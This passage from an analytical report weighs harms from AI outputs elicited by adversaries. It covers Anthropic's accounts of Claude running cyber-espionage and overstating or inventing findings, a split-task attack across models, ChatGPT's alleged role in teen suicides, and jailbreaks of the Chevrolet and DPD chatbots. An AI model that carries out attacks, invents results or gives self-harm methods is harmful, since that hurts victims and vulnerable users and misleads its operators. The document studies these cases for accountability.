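The best public evidence of actual misuse comes from the companies that run the models, since they can read attackers' requests. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes an operation that the company detected in September 2025 and attributes to a Chinese state-sponsored group. The group attacked roughly 30 organisations, including technology companies, banks, chemical manufacturers and government agencies, and broke into a few of them.

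Claude did an estimated 80 to 90% of the tactical work. It searched networks for weaknesses, wrote code to exploit them, tested stolen passwords and sorted stolen data by its value to an intelligence service. People chose the targets and approved the main steps, making perhaps four to six critical decisions for each target, according to Anthropic's summary of the campaign. In one example, Claude spent two to six hours extracting a database, and the human operator spent five to 20 minutes reviewing the results. The group had to check Claude's results carefully because Claude often overstated its findings and sometimes invented them, including passwords that didn't work.

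The group was well resourced and could presumably have broken into some of the same organisations without AI, so its q0 was not zero. Anthropic can see what Claude did but not what the group would have done without it. The clearest gain was in labour, which would have let the group attack more organisations at once.

The September 2026 report covers operations that Anthropic disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. It describes a much wider range of attackers, whose results varied greatly.

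| Who used Claude | What happened | What the AI contributed |
|---|---|---|
| A suspected Russian state espionage group | Stole over 300,000 national identity records from a North African government authority, and emails from at least eight organisations | Much of the work at every stage, under human direction |
| Suspected members of an extortion gang | Took data belonging to roughly 200 customers of one software company | Nearly all the work |
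| A lone French-speaking activist | Got inside at least 14 of 42 targets and published a tool for looking up people linked to a political movement by name | Attack tools and a search engine that would once have needed a team |
| A French advertising agency | Published at least 8,913 articles on about 70 fake news sites, most with little sign of real readers | Writing and rewriting the articles |
| A weapons group in northern Yemen | Test-fired a guided rocket, apparently without success | Guidance software, in place of human engineers |
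| A researcher working on bird flu | No reported injury, and a research plan still at an early stage | Mainly clerical help with data and study design |

The AI seems to have made the most difference in computer crime, where Claude could carry out the attack itself and check immediately whether it had worked. In other areas, the attacker still needed something a model couldn't supply, such as a rocket that flies or readers who care about a fake newspaper. The influence campaigns that reached the most people used state broadcasters that already had an audience.

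Of the cases in the table, the lone activist's is probably the best evidence of uplift. A state intelligence service can hire programmers, but one person without AI would have struggled to attack 42 organisations and build a search engine for tens of millions of stolen records. Anthropic found that none of the cyber operations depended on a technique new to defenders. The attackers used familiar methods on more targets, with fewer people. That raises the number of attacks even if each one is only as likely to succeed as before.

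A large AI contribution doesn't necessarily mean a large injury, though. In some of the most serious break-ins, a person directed every step. A deployer also can't use these cases to estimate how harmful misuse is on average, because Anthropic chose the most notable and novel ones.

Some attackers in the report apparently didn't need to extract forbidden content. The owners of a network of fake dating apps used Claude to run more than 4,700 invented personalities, which talked to at least 25,000 people in two weeks. Their instructions to the model looked like those of an ordinary roleplay or companion app, so a deployer that counted only jailbreaks would miss the whole operation. Each message might have been harmless in another setting, but here it was part of a fraud because the recipient thought a person had written it.

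### Where the defences belong

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor base a general argument on this problem in *AI safety is not a model property* (2024). They argue that whether an output is dangerous usually depends on facts the model doesn't have. A phishing email, for instance, is an ordinary email about an urgent deadline, and the malicious part is the web page it links to, so a model could avoid writing phishing emails only by refusing to write emails.

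Narayanan and Kapoor therefore argue that defences against misuse should mainly be outside the model, at the point where an attacker tries to use the output. Email scanners and lists of malicious web addresses stop phishing messages whether a person or a model wrote them. For biological weapons, they point out that much of the information is already online and that the hard parts are obtaining materials, growing the organism and spreading it. They want companies to assess marginal risk, which is the risk a model adds beyond that from existing models and other technology. This is the same comparison as q1 − q0, with rival systems included in q0.

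The essay's argument is about misuse that doesn't require a jailbreak, so it isn't a reason to ignore jailbreaks. Narayanan and Kapoor think jailbreaks may be fixable, and they don't consider safety training useless. They also make exceptions for content that is wrong however it is used, such as AI-generated child sexual abuse material, and for memorised copyrighted text.

In *AI Safety is Sometimes a Model Property*, Cullen O'Keefe (2024) replied that it sometimes makes sense to intervene at the level of the model and sometimes at the level of the system or its surroundings, and he objected to blanket statements that exclude either. Narayanan and Kapoor had already allowed exceptions, so the two positions are closer than the papers' titles suggest and differ mainly on how common the exceptions are.

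Later research gives Narayanan and Kapoor some support. *Adversaries Can Misuse Combinations of Safe Models* (Jones, Dragan and Steinhardt, 2025) showed that an attacker can divide a task between two models. A strong model that refuses harmful requests does the difficult parts, which look harmless, and a weaker model that refuses less often does the easy parts that are openly harmful. Together they produced vulnerable code, hacking scripts and manipulative tweets at much higher rates than either could alone. The strong model can supply most of the skill without breaking a rule, so a model can give attackers uplift even if it refuses every harmful request.

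The biological cases in Anthropic's September 2026 report support both sides. Filters on the stronger models blocked the bird flu researcher's work, so the researcher could get answers only from weaker models, and Anthropic judged that this substantially limited the uplift. This case is good evidence for safeguards close to the model. But in two other cases, researchers redesigned toxins with Claude largely unimpeded, because the same work might lead to painkillers. Anthropic concluded that filters could not reliably identify a user's intent from such requests, and that it should offer its most advanced biological capabilities only to vetted users.

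The essay's biggest weakness now is its age. In March 2024, Narayanan and Kapoor wanted early warning if AI ever became able to automate a complex cyberattack from start to finish. Anthropic reported something close to that 20 months later. An email scanner can catch a phishing message, but when the model is breaking into a network, the deployer may be the first to see the attack and the quickest to stop it. Outside defences are still necessary, but a deployer has less excuse for relying on them alone if its system can take actions as well as write text.

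### When the user lies to the system

Attackers often get help by lying about who they are or why they want it. If someone poses as a pharmacist to learn a lethal dose and then poisons a relative, most of the blame clearly belongs to the poisoner, but it is less clear how much belongs to the company whose chatbot provided the dose.

Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (2026), which sets out how the company wants its models to behave, notes that Claude usually can't verify who it is talking to. Claude may give more latitude to someone who appears to be a doctor, but should bear in mind that people pose as doctors to jailbreak it. The constitution suggests that Claude imagine everyone who might plausibly send the same message and choose the best response to all of them. It says some requests are dangerous enough to refuse even if only one sender in a million would use the answer to hurt others.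 The formula follows similar reasoning, since a tiny number of attackers can outweigh everyone else if L is large enough.

The constitution also holds Claude to a higher standard for harm it causes directly than for harm that happens through another person's free choice. It compares a locksmith who breaks into a house with one who teaches a lockpicking class to a future burglar. The teacher is less culpable, though not necessarily blameless. A chatbot that supplies a harmful recipe is more like the teacher, while one that breaks into a company's network on a user's orders is more like the locksmith who breaks in, even if the user lied about having permission.

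These are instructions for a model, so they settle little about what the company owes anyone. The Integrity Institute's *Examining Constitutional AI* describes the constitution as an alignment tool and not a source of legal liability. Critics writing in Lawfare, a publication on law and security, object that it gives Anthropic the final say but provides little detail on the implications for developers and end users. A shop that builds its chatbot on Claude would not find its own share of the responsibility defined there.

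The law is more definite on one part of the question. The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024), usually called the Product Liability Directive, lets people claim compensation for damage from defective products without proving negligence. According to the European Parliament's *Liability for defective products* (2024), it covers products placed on the market or put into service after 9 December 2026. It treats software as a product and, according to DataGuidance's summary, a developer of an AI system as its manufacturer.

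Under Article 13, a company's liability to the victim doesn't shrink because a third party also contributed to the damage. If a court found that a chatbot was defective and that the defect helped a poisoner, the company could not reduce the victim's compensation by pointing to the poisoner's crime or lies, though it might be able to recover some of the money from the poisoner under national law. A court may, however, reduce or remove the company's liability if the injured person was at fault, so a relative harmed by the poisoner would have a much stronger claim than a user who tricked the chatbot and then swallowed the poison.

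The victim would first have to show that the chatbot was defective, which may be difficult. A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect, and it isn't obvious that they are entitled to expect a chatbot to withstand hours of skilled deception. The recitals, the explanatory passages before the Directive's articles, are a further obstacle. As reproduced in EU Monitor's *Considerations on COM(2022)495*, they state that information is not a product and that liability should not extend to the content of digital files such as e-books. A company could argue that a recipe is only information, whatever software produced it. The victim could reply that the defect was in the software's safeguards. The company would find it harder to argue that code a chatbot runs against somebody's computer is only information.

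## When a private output injures the user, a person it describes or a rights holder

An output can also injure someone even if it never leaves the chat. It may hurt the person reading it, describe a real person falsely or degradingly, or copy a song or article that belongs to someone else. The claim that an own-session output injures nobody has to be true for all of these people, and it is much more plausible for some than for others.

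### The family's case in Raine v. OpenAI

Adam Raine, a 16-year-old in California, died by suicide on 11 April 2025 after months of conversations with ChatGPT. His parents found the conversations after his death and sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, that August.

In *Raine v. OpenAI Complaint* (2025), Matthew and Maria Raine allege that their son Adam began using ChatGPT for schoolwork in September 2024 and was soon confiding in it about anxiety and suicidal thoughts. They allege that from January 2025 it gave him detailed information about suicide methods. They also allege that it discouraged him from leaving a sign that the family might have noticed, and offered to draft a suicide note. According to the parents, OpenAI's own systems tracked his decline but never stopped the conversations.

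The parents say OpenAI designed the model to keep people talking by giving it a lasting memory, a show of human empathy and a tendency to agree with users. They also say the company released it despite knowing the danger to vulnerable users. Their claims include defective design, failure to warn, negligence and wrongful death. They describe Adam as an ordinary user, not an adversary.

OpenAI's reply, filed in November 2025, makes two separate arguments, one of them about causation. Carrier Management (2025), an insurance trade publication, reported that OpenAI said the full chat history showed the death "was not caused by ChatGPT". OpenAI said Adam had described years of suicidal thoughts that began before he used ChatGPT, and that ChatGPT had directed him to crisis resources and trusted people more than 100 times.

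OpenAI's other argument is misuse. Its filing attributes the harm at least partly to Adam's "misuse, unauthorised use, unintended use, unforeseeable use, and/or improper use", as quoted in PC Gamer's *OpenAI says teen's misuse of ChatGPT is to blame for his suicide*. OpenAI pointed out that its terms forbid using ChatGPT for self-harm and require anyone under 18 to have a parent's consent, according to Newser's *OpenAI Blames Teen's 'Misuse' of ChatGPT for His Suicide*. It also said Adam repeatedly disguised his intentions to get past the warnings, as The Decoder's *OpenAI rejects ChatGPT's blame for teen's suicide* reports. Jay Edelson, the family's lawyer, answered that Adam had used ChatGPT the way OpenAI programmed it to work. The New York Times had reported in August that Adam got the idea for the pretext from ChatGPT.

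Outsiders can't yet fully check either account. In *Our approach to mental health-related litigation* (2025), OpenAI objects that the parents quoted the chats selectively and says it gave the court the transcripts under seal. A December update adds that the family wanted to keep only part of them sealed.

No court has yet decided whether the misuse defence works. In February 2026 a San Francisco judge agreed to coordinate 12 lawsuits against OpenAI and paused them until a trial judge took over, according to MLex's *OpenAI wrongful death lawsuits coordinated in California state court* (2026). The San Francisco Focal's *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide* (2026) reports that by December the group had grown to 33 lawsuits under Judge Ethan Schulman. The parties are still arguing over whether ChatGPT is a product or a service, which affects whether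 stricter product liability rules apply.

The two arguments carry very different weight in harm accounting. If ChatGPT made no difference to whether Adam died, the deployer has no injury to attribute to its system, just as it has none when an output gives a poisoner no uplift. The misuse argument affects only blame. Even if it succeeded completely in court, the death would still be an injury in which the product played a part.

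Calling the misuse "unforeseeable" is also hard to reconcile with the rest of the defence, because a company that prohibits using its chatbot for self-harm has plainly foreseen that someone might use it that way. In California, misuse is generally a complete defence to a product claim only if it was so extraordinary that the maker could not reasonably have foreseen it.

### Whether effort amounts to consent

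The shop's slur seems harmless because the user consented to it, as an adult who wanted it and could stop at any time. Someone who coaxes a chatbot into a gruesome story and then sleeps badly has a slightly stronger complaint, but still a weak one. The user's effort to get the output matters in these cases because it is good evidence that they wanted the content and knew roughly what it would be.

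Wanting to read something is different from agreeing to be injured by it, especially when the injury is serious. A 16-year-old usually can't make a binding agreement about far smaller matters, and OpenAI's own terms require a parent's consent at that age. If Adam was too young to accept those terms alone, it would be odd to treat him as old enough to accept the risk of dying. OpenAI reportedly bases its defence on misuse and causation, without claiming outright that Adam consented, but people who dismiss every elicited output because "the user asked for it" are relying on consent.

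Adults in crisis raise the same problem. The Volokh Conspiracy's *The 12 Cases Consolidated as ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026) lists five wrongful-death claims among the eight cases discussed in the motion to coordinate, over the deaths of people aged 16, 17, 23, 26 and 48. Treating a suicidal person's persistence as consent leaves the people most at risk with the least protection, because that persistence may be a symptom of the crisis and so a reason for more concern.

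English law has dealt with a similar argument. In *Reeves v Commissioner of Police of the Metropolis* (1999), a prisoner whom the police knew to be a suicide risk died by suicide in a cell. The police argued that the prisoner's own deliberate act was the cause. The House of Lords rejected this argument because the police had a duty to guard against that very act, but it halved the damages to reflect the prisoner's share of responsibility. A safeguard against self-harm has the same purpose as the police's duty, so it makes little sense to disregard its failure because the user was trying to harm themselves.

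The comparison has limits. The police had one prisoner in a locked cell, while a chatbot company has hundreds of millions of users and can't identify most of them. Novelists, nurses and bereaved relatives ask about suicide for good reasons. Refusing all of them would be over-refusal, which means refusing legitimate requests because they resemble harmful ones. It might also drive away people who would have accepted help. These are strong reasons not to expect perfect safeguards, but they don't affect whether an injury occurred.

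How much effort it takes to get past the safeguards also matters. In *Evaluation of Alignment Between Large Language Models and Expert Clinicians in Suicide Risk Assessment*, Ryan McBain and colleagues (2025) had 13 clinicians rate 30 hypothetical questions by risk, then put each question to ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini 100 times without trying to bypass their safeguards. None of the three directly answered the questions in the highest risk category. In the category just below, ChatGPT answered directly 78% of the time, Claude 69% and Gemini 20%. So a user could get some risky answers without any special effort.

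In a 2025 study, Annika Schoene and Cansu Canca of Northeastern University did try to get past the safeguards of six widely available models. They got detailed harmful content even though the simulated user had already expressed an intention to self-harm. Both studies used models that companies have since replaced, so the rates probably don't describe current products. But the studies do show that a user could get past a safeguard without being a skilled or especially determined attacker.

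Eight US state attorneys general made a similar point when they sued OpenAI in October 2026. Their complaints describe some of the guardrails as easy to circumvent, according to *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026). OpenAI acknowledged in August 2025 that its safeguards could become less reliable in long conversations. A lonely teenager who talks to a chatbot for months may therefore get past them without trying to. A log that records only the number of messages could make that teenager look like a persistent adversary.

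Another death shows that a successful pretext is weak evidence of consent. OECD's *Teenager Dies by Suicide After ChatGPT Provides Harmful Advice* (2026) summarises the case of Luca Walker, a 16-year-old from Hampshire in England, who got past ChatGPT's safeguards by giving a false reason for asking. The AI-generated summary treats the chatbot's failure as directly contributing to the death. The monitor's labels are less consistent in Adam Raine's case. In OECD's *Lawsuit Filed After Teen Suicide Linked to ChatGPT Responses in California* (2025), one automated label classes a news report of the case as an AI incident despite the misuse argument. Another classes a report of the case as background information because the parties dispute what part the AI played. The second label is defensible while causation is in doubt, but misuse alone would be a bad reason for it.

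A deployer will usually not know whether the user came to harm after a conversation. A professional tester and a teenager in crisis can leave nearly identical transcripts, so it would be wrong to record an injury for every such transcript, or to record nothing. Until the deployer learns more, it is sensible to record a risk of injury to the user and to note separately how much effort the user appears to have made to elicit the output.

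### False statements about a real person

Suppose a user spends an evening getting the shop's chatbot to claim falsely that a neighbour is a thief. The neighbour had no part in the conversation, so the user's consent can't cover them. But defamation law protects reputation, which depends on what other people think, so it requires publication, meaning that the statement reaches at least one person other than its subject.

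The accusation has not been published if the neighbour is the user and nobody else reads it, but if the user is someone else, that one reader can be enough. An output can therefore be private in the sense of this report's hard case and still meet the legal test for publication.

*Walters v. OpenAI*, which a Georgia trial court decided in May 2025, concerned a ChatGPT output that only one person read. That reader, Frederick Riehl, a journalist who edits a website about guns, had asked ChatGPT to summarise a lawsuit that a gun-rights group had brought against Washington State's attorney general. ChatGPT wrote that the suit accused Mark Walters, a radio host, of embezzling money from the group. Walters had nothing to do with the case. Riehl had some of the real documents, worked out within about an hour and a half that the accusation was false, and never published it.

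Judge Tracie Cason ruled for OpenAI for several independent reasons. A reasonable reader in Riehl's position would not have taken the output as fact, given ChatGPT's warnings that it could be wrong and the signs in the conversation that it could not read the document. Riehl did not in fact believe it. Walters had not shown that OpenAI was negligent, let alone that it had the higher degree of fault that public figures must prove. He also conceded that the statement had caused no actual damages.

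The small audience alone was not enough to defeat the claim. It mattered more that Riehl, the only reader, did not believe the statement. An adversary who spent hours forcing a chatbot to make an accusation is even less likely to believe it. The reasoning therefore fits the hard case well, although it comes from one trial court whose ruling does not bind other courts.

A private output can harm the person it describes if the user believes it. A jealous husband might repeatedly ask a chatbot whether his wife is having an affair, rejecting every cautious answer until it invents a lover. If he believes that answer, his wife may suffer a good deal, even if nobody else reads it. The effort he put into eliciting it does not lessen her suffering.

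American courts also generally bar a defamation claim if the claimant consented to the publication or procured it. A politician who hires someone to jailbreak a chatbot until it writes a false accusation against him could not collect damages. Otherwise, anyone could arrange their own injury and make the deployer pay for it. The court did not decide *Walters* on this ground, since Riehl was not acting for Walters.

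Courts have sometimes let people sue over a publication they elicited themselves. In an English case from 1849, the Duke of Brunswick sent an agent to buy a 17-year-old copy of a newspaper, then sued over an article in it. The court treated the sale to the agent as a new publication. According to the *Restatement (Second) of Torts*, an influential summary of American law, people who investigate in good faith what someone is saying about them don't lose their claim when the speaker repeats the statement.

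The distinction is useful outside court too. Suppose a woman hears that the shop's chatbot has been calling her a thief, and she asks a friend to check. If the friend makes an honest inquiry and the chatbot repeats the accusation after a single question, that suggests other customers have seen it too. If the friend needs 300 attempts and dictates most of the accusation, the woman has almost no reason to think anyone else has seen it. The first output may belong in the deployer's record of injuries, and the deployer can leave the second out.

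Data protection law protects a different interest from defamation law, and its accuracy rule applies even if no one else reads the output. Arve Hjalmar Holmen, a Norwegian man, asked ChatGPT about himself and got an invented story that he had murdered two of his children, mixed with true details such as his home town. In March 2025 the privacy group noyb complained to Norway's data protection authority on his behalf, relying on the European rule that personal data must be accurate. Holmen had asked an ordinary question, so this isn't a case of an elicited output. But it shows that a false statement can wrong its subject even when it isn't defamatory because no one else has read it.

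### Intimate images that nobody shares

If the output is a realistic sexual image of the neighbour, it hardly matters that the user, who asked for it, knows it is fake. The neighbour's complaint is that someone used their face and body for a purpose they never agreed to.

Some laws still apply only when the image reaches other people. The US Take It Down Act of 2025 makes it a crime to publish intimate images of a person without consent, including ones made with AI, but doesn't punish an adult for privately making such an image of another adult. The UK's Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 went further, creating offences of making such an image without consent and of asking for one to be made, even if the maker never shows it to anybody. In both countries, the criminal law on sexual images of children covers much more than sharing.

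Most people think that someone who secretly watches a neighbour undress wrongs the neighbour, even if the watcher is never caught. People who oppose punishing private creation can argue that a person who never learns of an image is no worse off, but that argument would also excuse the watcher. Their comparison with fantasies and private sketches, which the law doesn't punish, is stronger, and a crude drawing probably is closer to a fantasy than to spying. But people can mistake a convincing image for a photograph, and the file remains on a device from which someone can copy it years later.

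A private image creates a lasting risk of injury, even if one counts only injuries that the victim notices. If making the image is itself a wrong, as UK law assumes, the wrong is complete before anyone else sees it. The user's skill in defeating the safeguards then does not excuse the wrong to the person shown, though it may affect how much of the blame the deployer shares. Women who say that xAI's Grok chatbot produced sexual images of them are pursuing a proposed class action in California, according to Law360's *Grok-Maker Can't Get Deepfake Suit Paused Or Transferred*, though the best-known Grok images were far from private.

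### Copies of protected works

The New York Times sued OpenAI and Microsoft in December 2023 for using its articles to train AI models without permission. Its complaint came with 100 examples of GPT-4 reproducing passages of its journalism almost word for word.

OpenAI responded in February 2024 that the Times had paid someone to "hack" its products. It said the results were highly unusual, had taken tens of thousands of attempts and depended on deceptive prompts that broke its terms of use. It argued that normal people don't use ChatGPT this way, and that the newspaper had given the model parts of the articles it wanted reproduced. The Times replied that the accusation was false and irrelevant. It said it had used the opening words of its own articles to look for evidence that OpenAI had copied them, and that OpenAI was really objecting to being found out.

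This case is similar to the dispute over the slur. The newspaper's investigators already had the articles they extracted, and nobody else saw the outputs. Each of the 100 outputs cost the Times almost nothing, since no subscriber cancelled because of them. But the newspaper was suing over the copying that made the outputs possible, and over what other users might obtain.

In April 2025 Judge Sidney Stein let the main copyright claims go ahead, including the claim that OpenAI contributed to infringement by its users. He found it plausible, at that early stage, that users had infringed. The newspaper and other publishers later sought a large sample of ChatGPT's conversation logs, partly to answer the charge that they had manufactured their evidence. In November 2025 Magistrate Judge Ona Wang ordered OpenAI to hand over 20 million conversations with identifying details removed, and Stein upheld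 the order in January 2026. These rulings did not decide whether OpenAI had infringed or whether "hacking" was a fair description. The logs were still the right evidence to seek, because only other users' conversations can show whether the copies appear when no one is working hard to extract them.

In November 2025, the Munich I Regional Court in Germany went further and held OpenAI responsible for copies of song lyrics in its models' outputs. GEMA, which collects royalties for songwriters and composers, had sued over the lyrics of nine well-known German songs. OpenAI argued that its users should answer for any copies because they produce the outputs by writing the prompts. The court disagreed because OpenAI had chosen the training data and built and run the models, and GEMA had obtained the lyrics with simple requests that did not determine the content of the answers. The judgment was open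 to appeal.

The simplicity of the requests was important to that reasoning. A user who supplies most of a lyric and asks for the missing line contributes much more, and the Munich court did not have to decide who would be responsible in that situation. If OpenAI's account of the Times's prompts is accurate, the Times case is closer to that situation. So *GEMA* establishes that a deployer can't pass responsibility to the user merely because the user typed the request, but not that the deployer is liable for every copy an adversary can extract.

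The court also held that the models had memorised the lyrics and that this stored form was an infringing copy. On that view, the infringement would exist even if no one ever saw an output, and GEMA's prompts only revealed it. Courts disagree about this. A week earlier, in *Getty Images v Stability AI*, the High Court in London had held that an image model was not an infringing copy of the photographs used to train it, because it did not store them.

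### Which wrongs depend on a viewer

The size of the audience decides some of these cases and is irrelevant to others. The extractor's effort varies just as much in importance.

| Possible wrong | Does it need a viewer besides the user? | What the user's effort changes |
|---|---|---|
| Distress at a slur or a gruesome story | No | Nearly everything, if the user is an adult who wanted it |
| Self-harm | No | Very little, if the user is a child or in crisis |
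| Defamation | No, if the user is someone other than the person described | It makes belief less likely, and the claim fails if the claimant arranged the statement |
| Intimate image of a real person | Not where making it is an offence | Nothing for the person shown, though the deployer may deserve less blame |
| Copy of a protected work | Not for the act of copying | It may move responsibility towards the user |

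If an output could damage somebody's reputation but only the user saw it, and the user didn't believe it, the deployer has good reason to record little or no harm. If the output is an intimate image, the fact that nobody else has seen it mainly suggests that the injury could still get worse. In a conversation about suicide, the lack of another reader can add to the danger, because nobody is there to notice that the user needs help.

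## Damage to the deployer's reputation

The slur at the shop didn't spread because the user kept no copy. If the user had posted a screenshot, thousands of people might have seen it, and the shop might have lost customers over something its chatbot would never have written to them. Microsoft lists misbehaving in a "newsworthy and screenshot-able way" among the risks of a jailbreak, alongside generating ransomware and leaking data.

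### From a private chat to a news story

A screenshot of a harmful output doesn't affect the deployer's reputation while it stays on the user's device. The output stops being private when the user shows it to someone else, usually by posting it online. Other people then repost it and try the trick themselves, reporters ask the deployer for comment, and the deployer repairs the chatbot or switches it off.

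Attacker-elicited output can damage the deployer's reputation only if someone publishes it. Microsoft's Tay and xAI's Grok were exceptions because their outputs appeared directly on social media. The person who publishes an output most widely may not be the one who elicited it.

### A Chevrolet for one dollar

In December 2023, Chris White, a software engineer, was looking at cars on the website of Chevrolet of Watsonville, a California dealership. White noticed that the site's chat window was "powered by ChatGPT" and asked it to write a computer program, which it did. According to Business Insider's *A car dealership added an AI chatbot to its site* (2023), White posted screenshots on the social network Mastodon, where they got thousands of likes and reposts. Hours later, somebody else copied them to X, where they went viral.

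Other people then came to the site to see what else the chatbot would do. Chris Bakke, a software developer, told the chatbot to call each of its responses a legally binding offer at the end, however ridiculous the question. He then offered $1 for a 2024 Chevy Tahoe, and the chatbot accepted. VentureBeat reported that the car's list price started at $58,195. Bakke posted the exchange on X, where it had over 20 million views, according to the news site Colombia One.

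Bakke's trick took very little effort, but most visitors were less successful. Aharon Horwitz, chief executive of Fullpath, which supplied the chatbot, told Business Insider that the logs showed people "at it for hours". Horwitz (2023), in *What Really Happened When Fullpath's ChatGPT Chatbot Went Viral*, counted 3,000 attempts to make the chatbot say silly things and said that 99% failed, which leaves about 30 successes. Fullpath gave a more favorable account in *There Were More Than 3,000+ Attempts To Hack Dealership's AI Chatbot*, an article on the car website The Autopian, describing the 3,000 as attempts to hack the chat and saying it stopped every one.

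Fullpath learned of the problem from an automatic alert about unusual traffic. The Decoder reported that a user got past a new safeguard by posing as OpenAI's Sam Altman, and that the chat was then offline. Other dealerships began disabling their chatbots too. When The Autopian tested the chatbots about a day after the first posts, they refused anything unrelated to cars, so its reporters had to assume the screenshots were authentic.

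Upworthy's *Software engineer tricks a car dealership chatbot* confirms that the dealership didn't sell anyone a car for a dollar, and Business Insider noted that the deal was not legally binding. Nobody has published a figure for lost sales. The only demonstrable losses are some staff time and a period without the chatbot. Fullpath may even have benefited, since Horwitz ended the blog post by offering dealers a free 30-day trial "in honor of the viral traffic".

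The AI Incident Database's *Chevrolet Dealer Chatbot Agrees to Sell Tahoe for $1* nevertheless records the episode as an incident. The only harmed parties it lists are the dealership and General Motors, which makes Chevrolets.

### The DPD poem

A month later, Ashley Beauchamp, a musician in London, asked the delivery company DPD's chatbot about a missing parcel. It couldn't give him any information, pass him to a human or give him the call centre's number, he told IBTimes UK (*DPD Disables AI Chatbot After It Swears*). So he began to play with it, first asking it for a joke, Fortune (2024) reported.

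A customer needed only a few requests to get DPD's chatbot to criticise the company, according to the BBC's *DPD error caused chatbot to swear at customer*. When he asked it to recommend better delivery firms and to "exaggerate and be over the top in your hatred", it replied that DPD was the worst delivery firm in the world. It was also "easily convinced" to criticise DPD in a haiku and to swear at him.

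Only Beauchamp saw any of this until he posted screenshots on X on 18 January 2024. One post got 800,000 views in 24 hours. DPD said an error had occurred after a system update and that it had immediately disabled the AI part of the chat. Customers could still reach human staff by phone or WhatsApp, so losing the chatbot probably did them little harm.

The AI Incident Database's *Chatbot for DPD Malfunctioned and Swore at Customers* lists both DPD and Beauchamp as harmed. Beauchamp had a real grievance because the chatbot couldn't help him find his parcel, but that was true before he provoked it. The parcel was still missing after his post had spread, and he joked that this was "probably on me", according to TechInformed. A deployer should record such a failure to help a customer, but the swearing that made the news added almost nothing to the harm he suffered.

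DPD's accounts for 2024 show no obvious damage. The trade publication Motor Transport reported that DPD's UK revenue rose by 0.6% to £1.5 billion, and its parent company, Geopost (2025), reported delivering 2.3% more parcels worldwide. DPD's UK profit before tax fell by 24.6%, or about £65 million. But operating profit, where lost customers would show up, fell by only about £7 million, and DPD blamed a weak economy and rising costs. These totals are too coarse to rule out a small loss. If DPD had lost £1.5 million in sales because of the poem, that would have been only 0.1% of its revenue, too little to notice in the results.

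### How much companies lose

Those who count reputational damage as harm can argue that it is a real loss, that it falls on staff and shareholders who did nothing wrong, and that the deployer could have foreseen it. The last point is hard to dispute, since DPD had a month's warning from the Watsonville incident. The BBC also notes that Snap told users when it launched a chatbot in 2023 that its responses might be harmful or misleading.

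The size and duration of the loss are much less certain. Most of the research consists of event studies, which compare a company's share price after an event with the price predicted from movements in the wider market. The difference is called the abnormal return. *Are companies better off with AI?* (Song, Deng and Wang, 2024) studied 120 AI service failures at listed companies and found that the failures reduced the companies' value. Losses were larger for smaller companies and for more recent failures. Accuracy failures reduced value the most, followed by safety, privacy and fairness failures. This suggests that investors worry more about a chatbot that misinforms sincere customers than about one that is rude when a user asks it to be.

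*How artificial intelligence incidents affect banks and financial services firms?* (2024) found a much larger drop, with an average short-term abnormal return of −21.04% after AI incidents. But it covered only five American firms, and an average of five can depend almost entirely on one of them. If one firm had lost 80% and the other four about 6% each, the average would have been the same.

Research on cyberattacks gives another reason for caution. *Reassessing the market impact of cyber incidents* measured abnormal returns around incidents reported between 2012 and 2022. Share prices become more volatile around such events, and different companies' returns tend to move together, both of which make chance movements look more meaningful than they are. After correcting for these effects, the study found no statistically significant loss across the market, unlike earlier research. Chance movements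 could easily look like real losses in studies of AI incidents too.

Investors seem to expect some losses from AI. Ceccarelli and Wang (2026), in *The Social Risks of Generative AI*, looked at American companies outside the technology industry in the two weeks after ChatGPT's release. Companies with poor ratings for managing environmental, social and governance risks did 4 percentage points worse than those with good ratings, after the researchers controlled for how much each stood to gain from AI. The effect was strongest for ratings of privacy and data security. This is evidence of what investors feared before anything had gone wrong, and they seem to have worried more about data breaches than about offensive text.

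None of these results separates failures that a user provoked from failures that ordinary customers ran into. Share prices over a few days are also a poor measure of lasting losses, and small shops don't have share prices. So there is little evidence that a prank does a company lasting commercial damage, and in the two best-known cases nobody has shown more than a brief disruption.

### Whether the publisher is to blame

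One objection to counting the loss is that the adversary caused it by choosing to publish. Horwitz made a version of this argument when he said normal shoppers don't behave this way. A reader of The Autopian who had managed call centres for a decade replied that pranks are "absolutely normal behavior".

The public may not accept the argument either. A YouGov survey of 18,000 consumers in 17 markets asked who is responsible for making sure chatbots give accurate information. According to Research Live's *Brands deemed 'most to blame' for chatbot errors, study suggests*, 54% chose the company using the chatbot, 26% its developer and only 3% customers. However, the question was about accuracy, and people might well answer differently about a customer who had asked the chatbot for abusive output.

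Other evidence is just as indirect. *The AI Double Standard* (2024) cites experiments by Stuart and Kneer in which people blamed an AI less for a bad outcome than for a neutral one. Their explanation was that after a bad outcome, people look for a human to hold responsible, such as the AI's creator. That would be bad for a deployer. On the other hand, the Future of Life Institute (2016) got the impression from press coverage of Tay that people have some tendency to blame the trolls. This is weak evidence, since it is one commentator's reading of the headlines, but it at least concerns a chatbot that users had deliberately provoked.

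The shop could lose money even if everyone blamed the adversary, because blame and loss are separate questions, as with the misuse argument in the Raine case. Until somebody publishes the output, though, the shop faces only a risk of loss. If one extracted output in 500 became a popular post, and each such post cost the shop £10,000 in staff time and lost sales, the expected cost of each extracted output would be £20. That cost would be practically zero if the user kept no copy.

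The real probability is hard to estimate. About 30 attempts succeeded at Watsonville and a handful of posts went viral, but many of the visitors came because they had seen earlier posts and wanted to make their own. Someone who jailbreaks a chatbot out of private curiosity is presumably much less likely to publish the result.

### Whether a company's loss is an injury

Another objection is that damage to a company is not an injury to the public. The OECD's short definition of an incident doesn't mention reputation, but *Defining AI Incidents and Related Terms* (Perset and Aranda, 2024), which explains the definition, includes reputational harm to organisations under harm to property. On this reading, the shop's slur could become an incident once the user posts it. It might be a hazard before then, since it could plausibly end up online.

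The OECD's automated monitor reaches a similar result for a different reason. Its entry *DPD AI Chatbot Disabled After Swearing and Criticism* (2024) labels the episode an incident because damage to customer trust and the company's reputation "can be considered harm to communities". Like the monitor's entries on jailbreaks, it doesn't identify the community.

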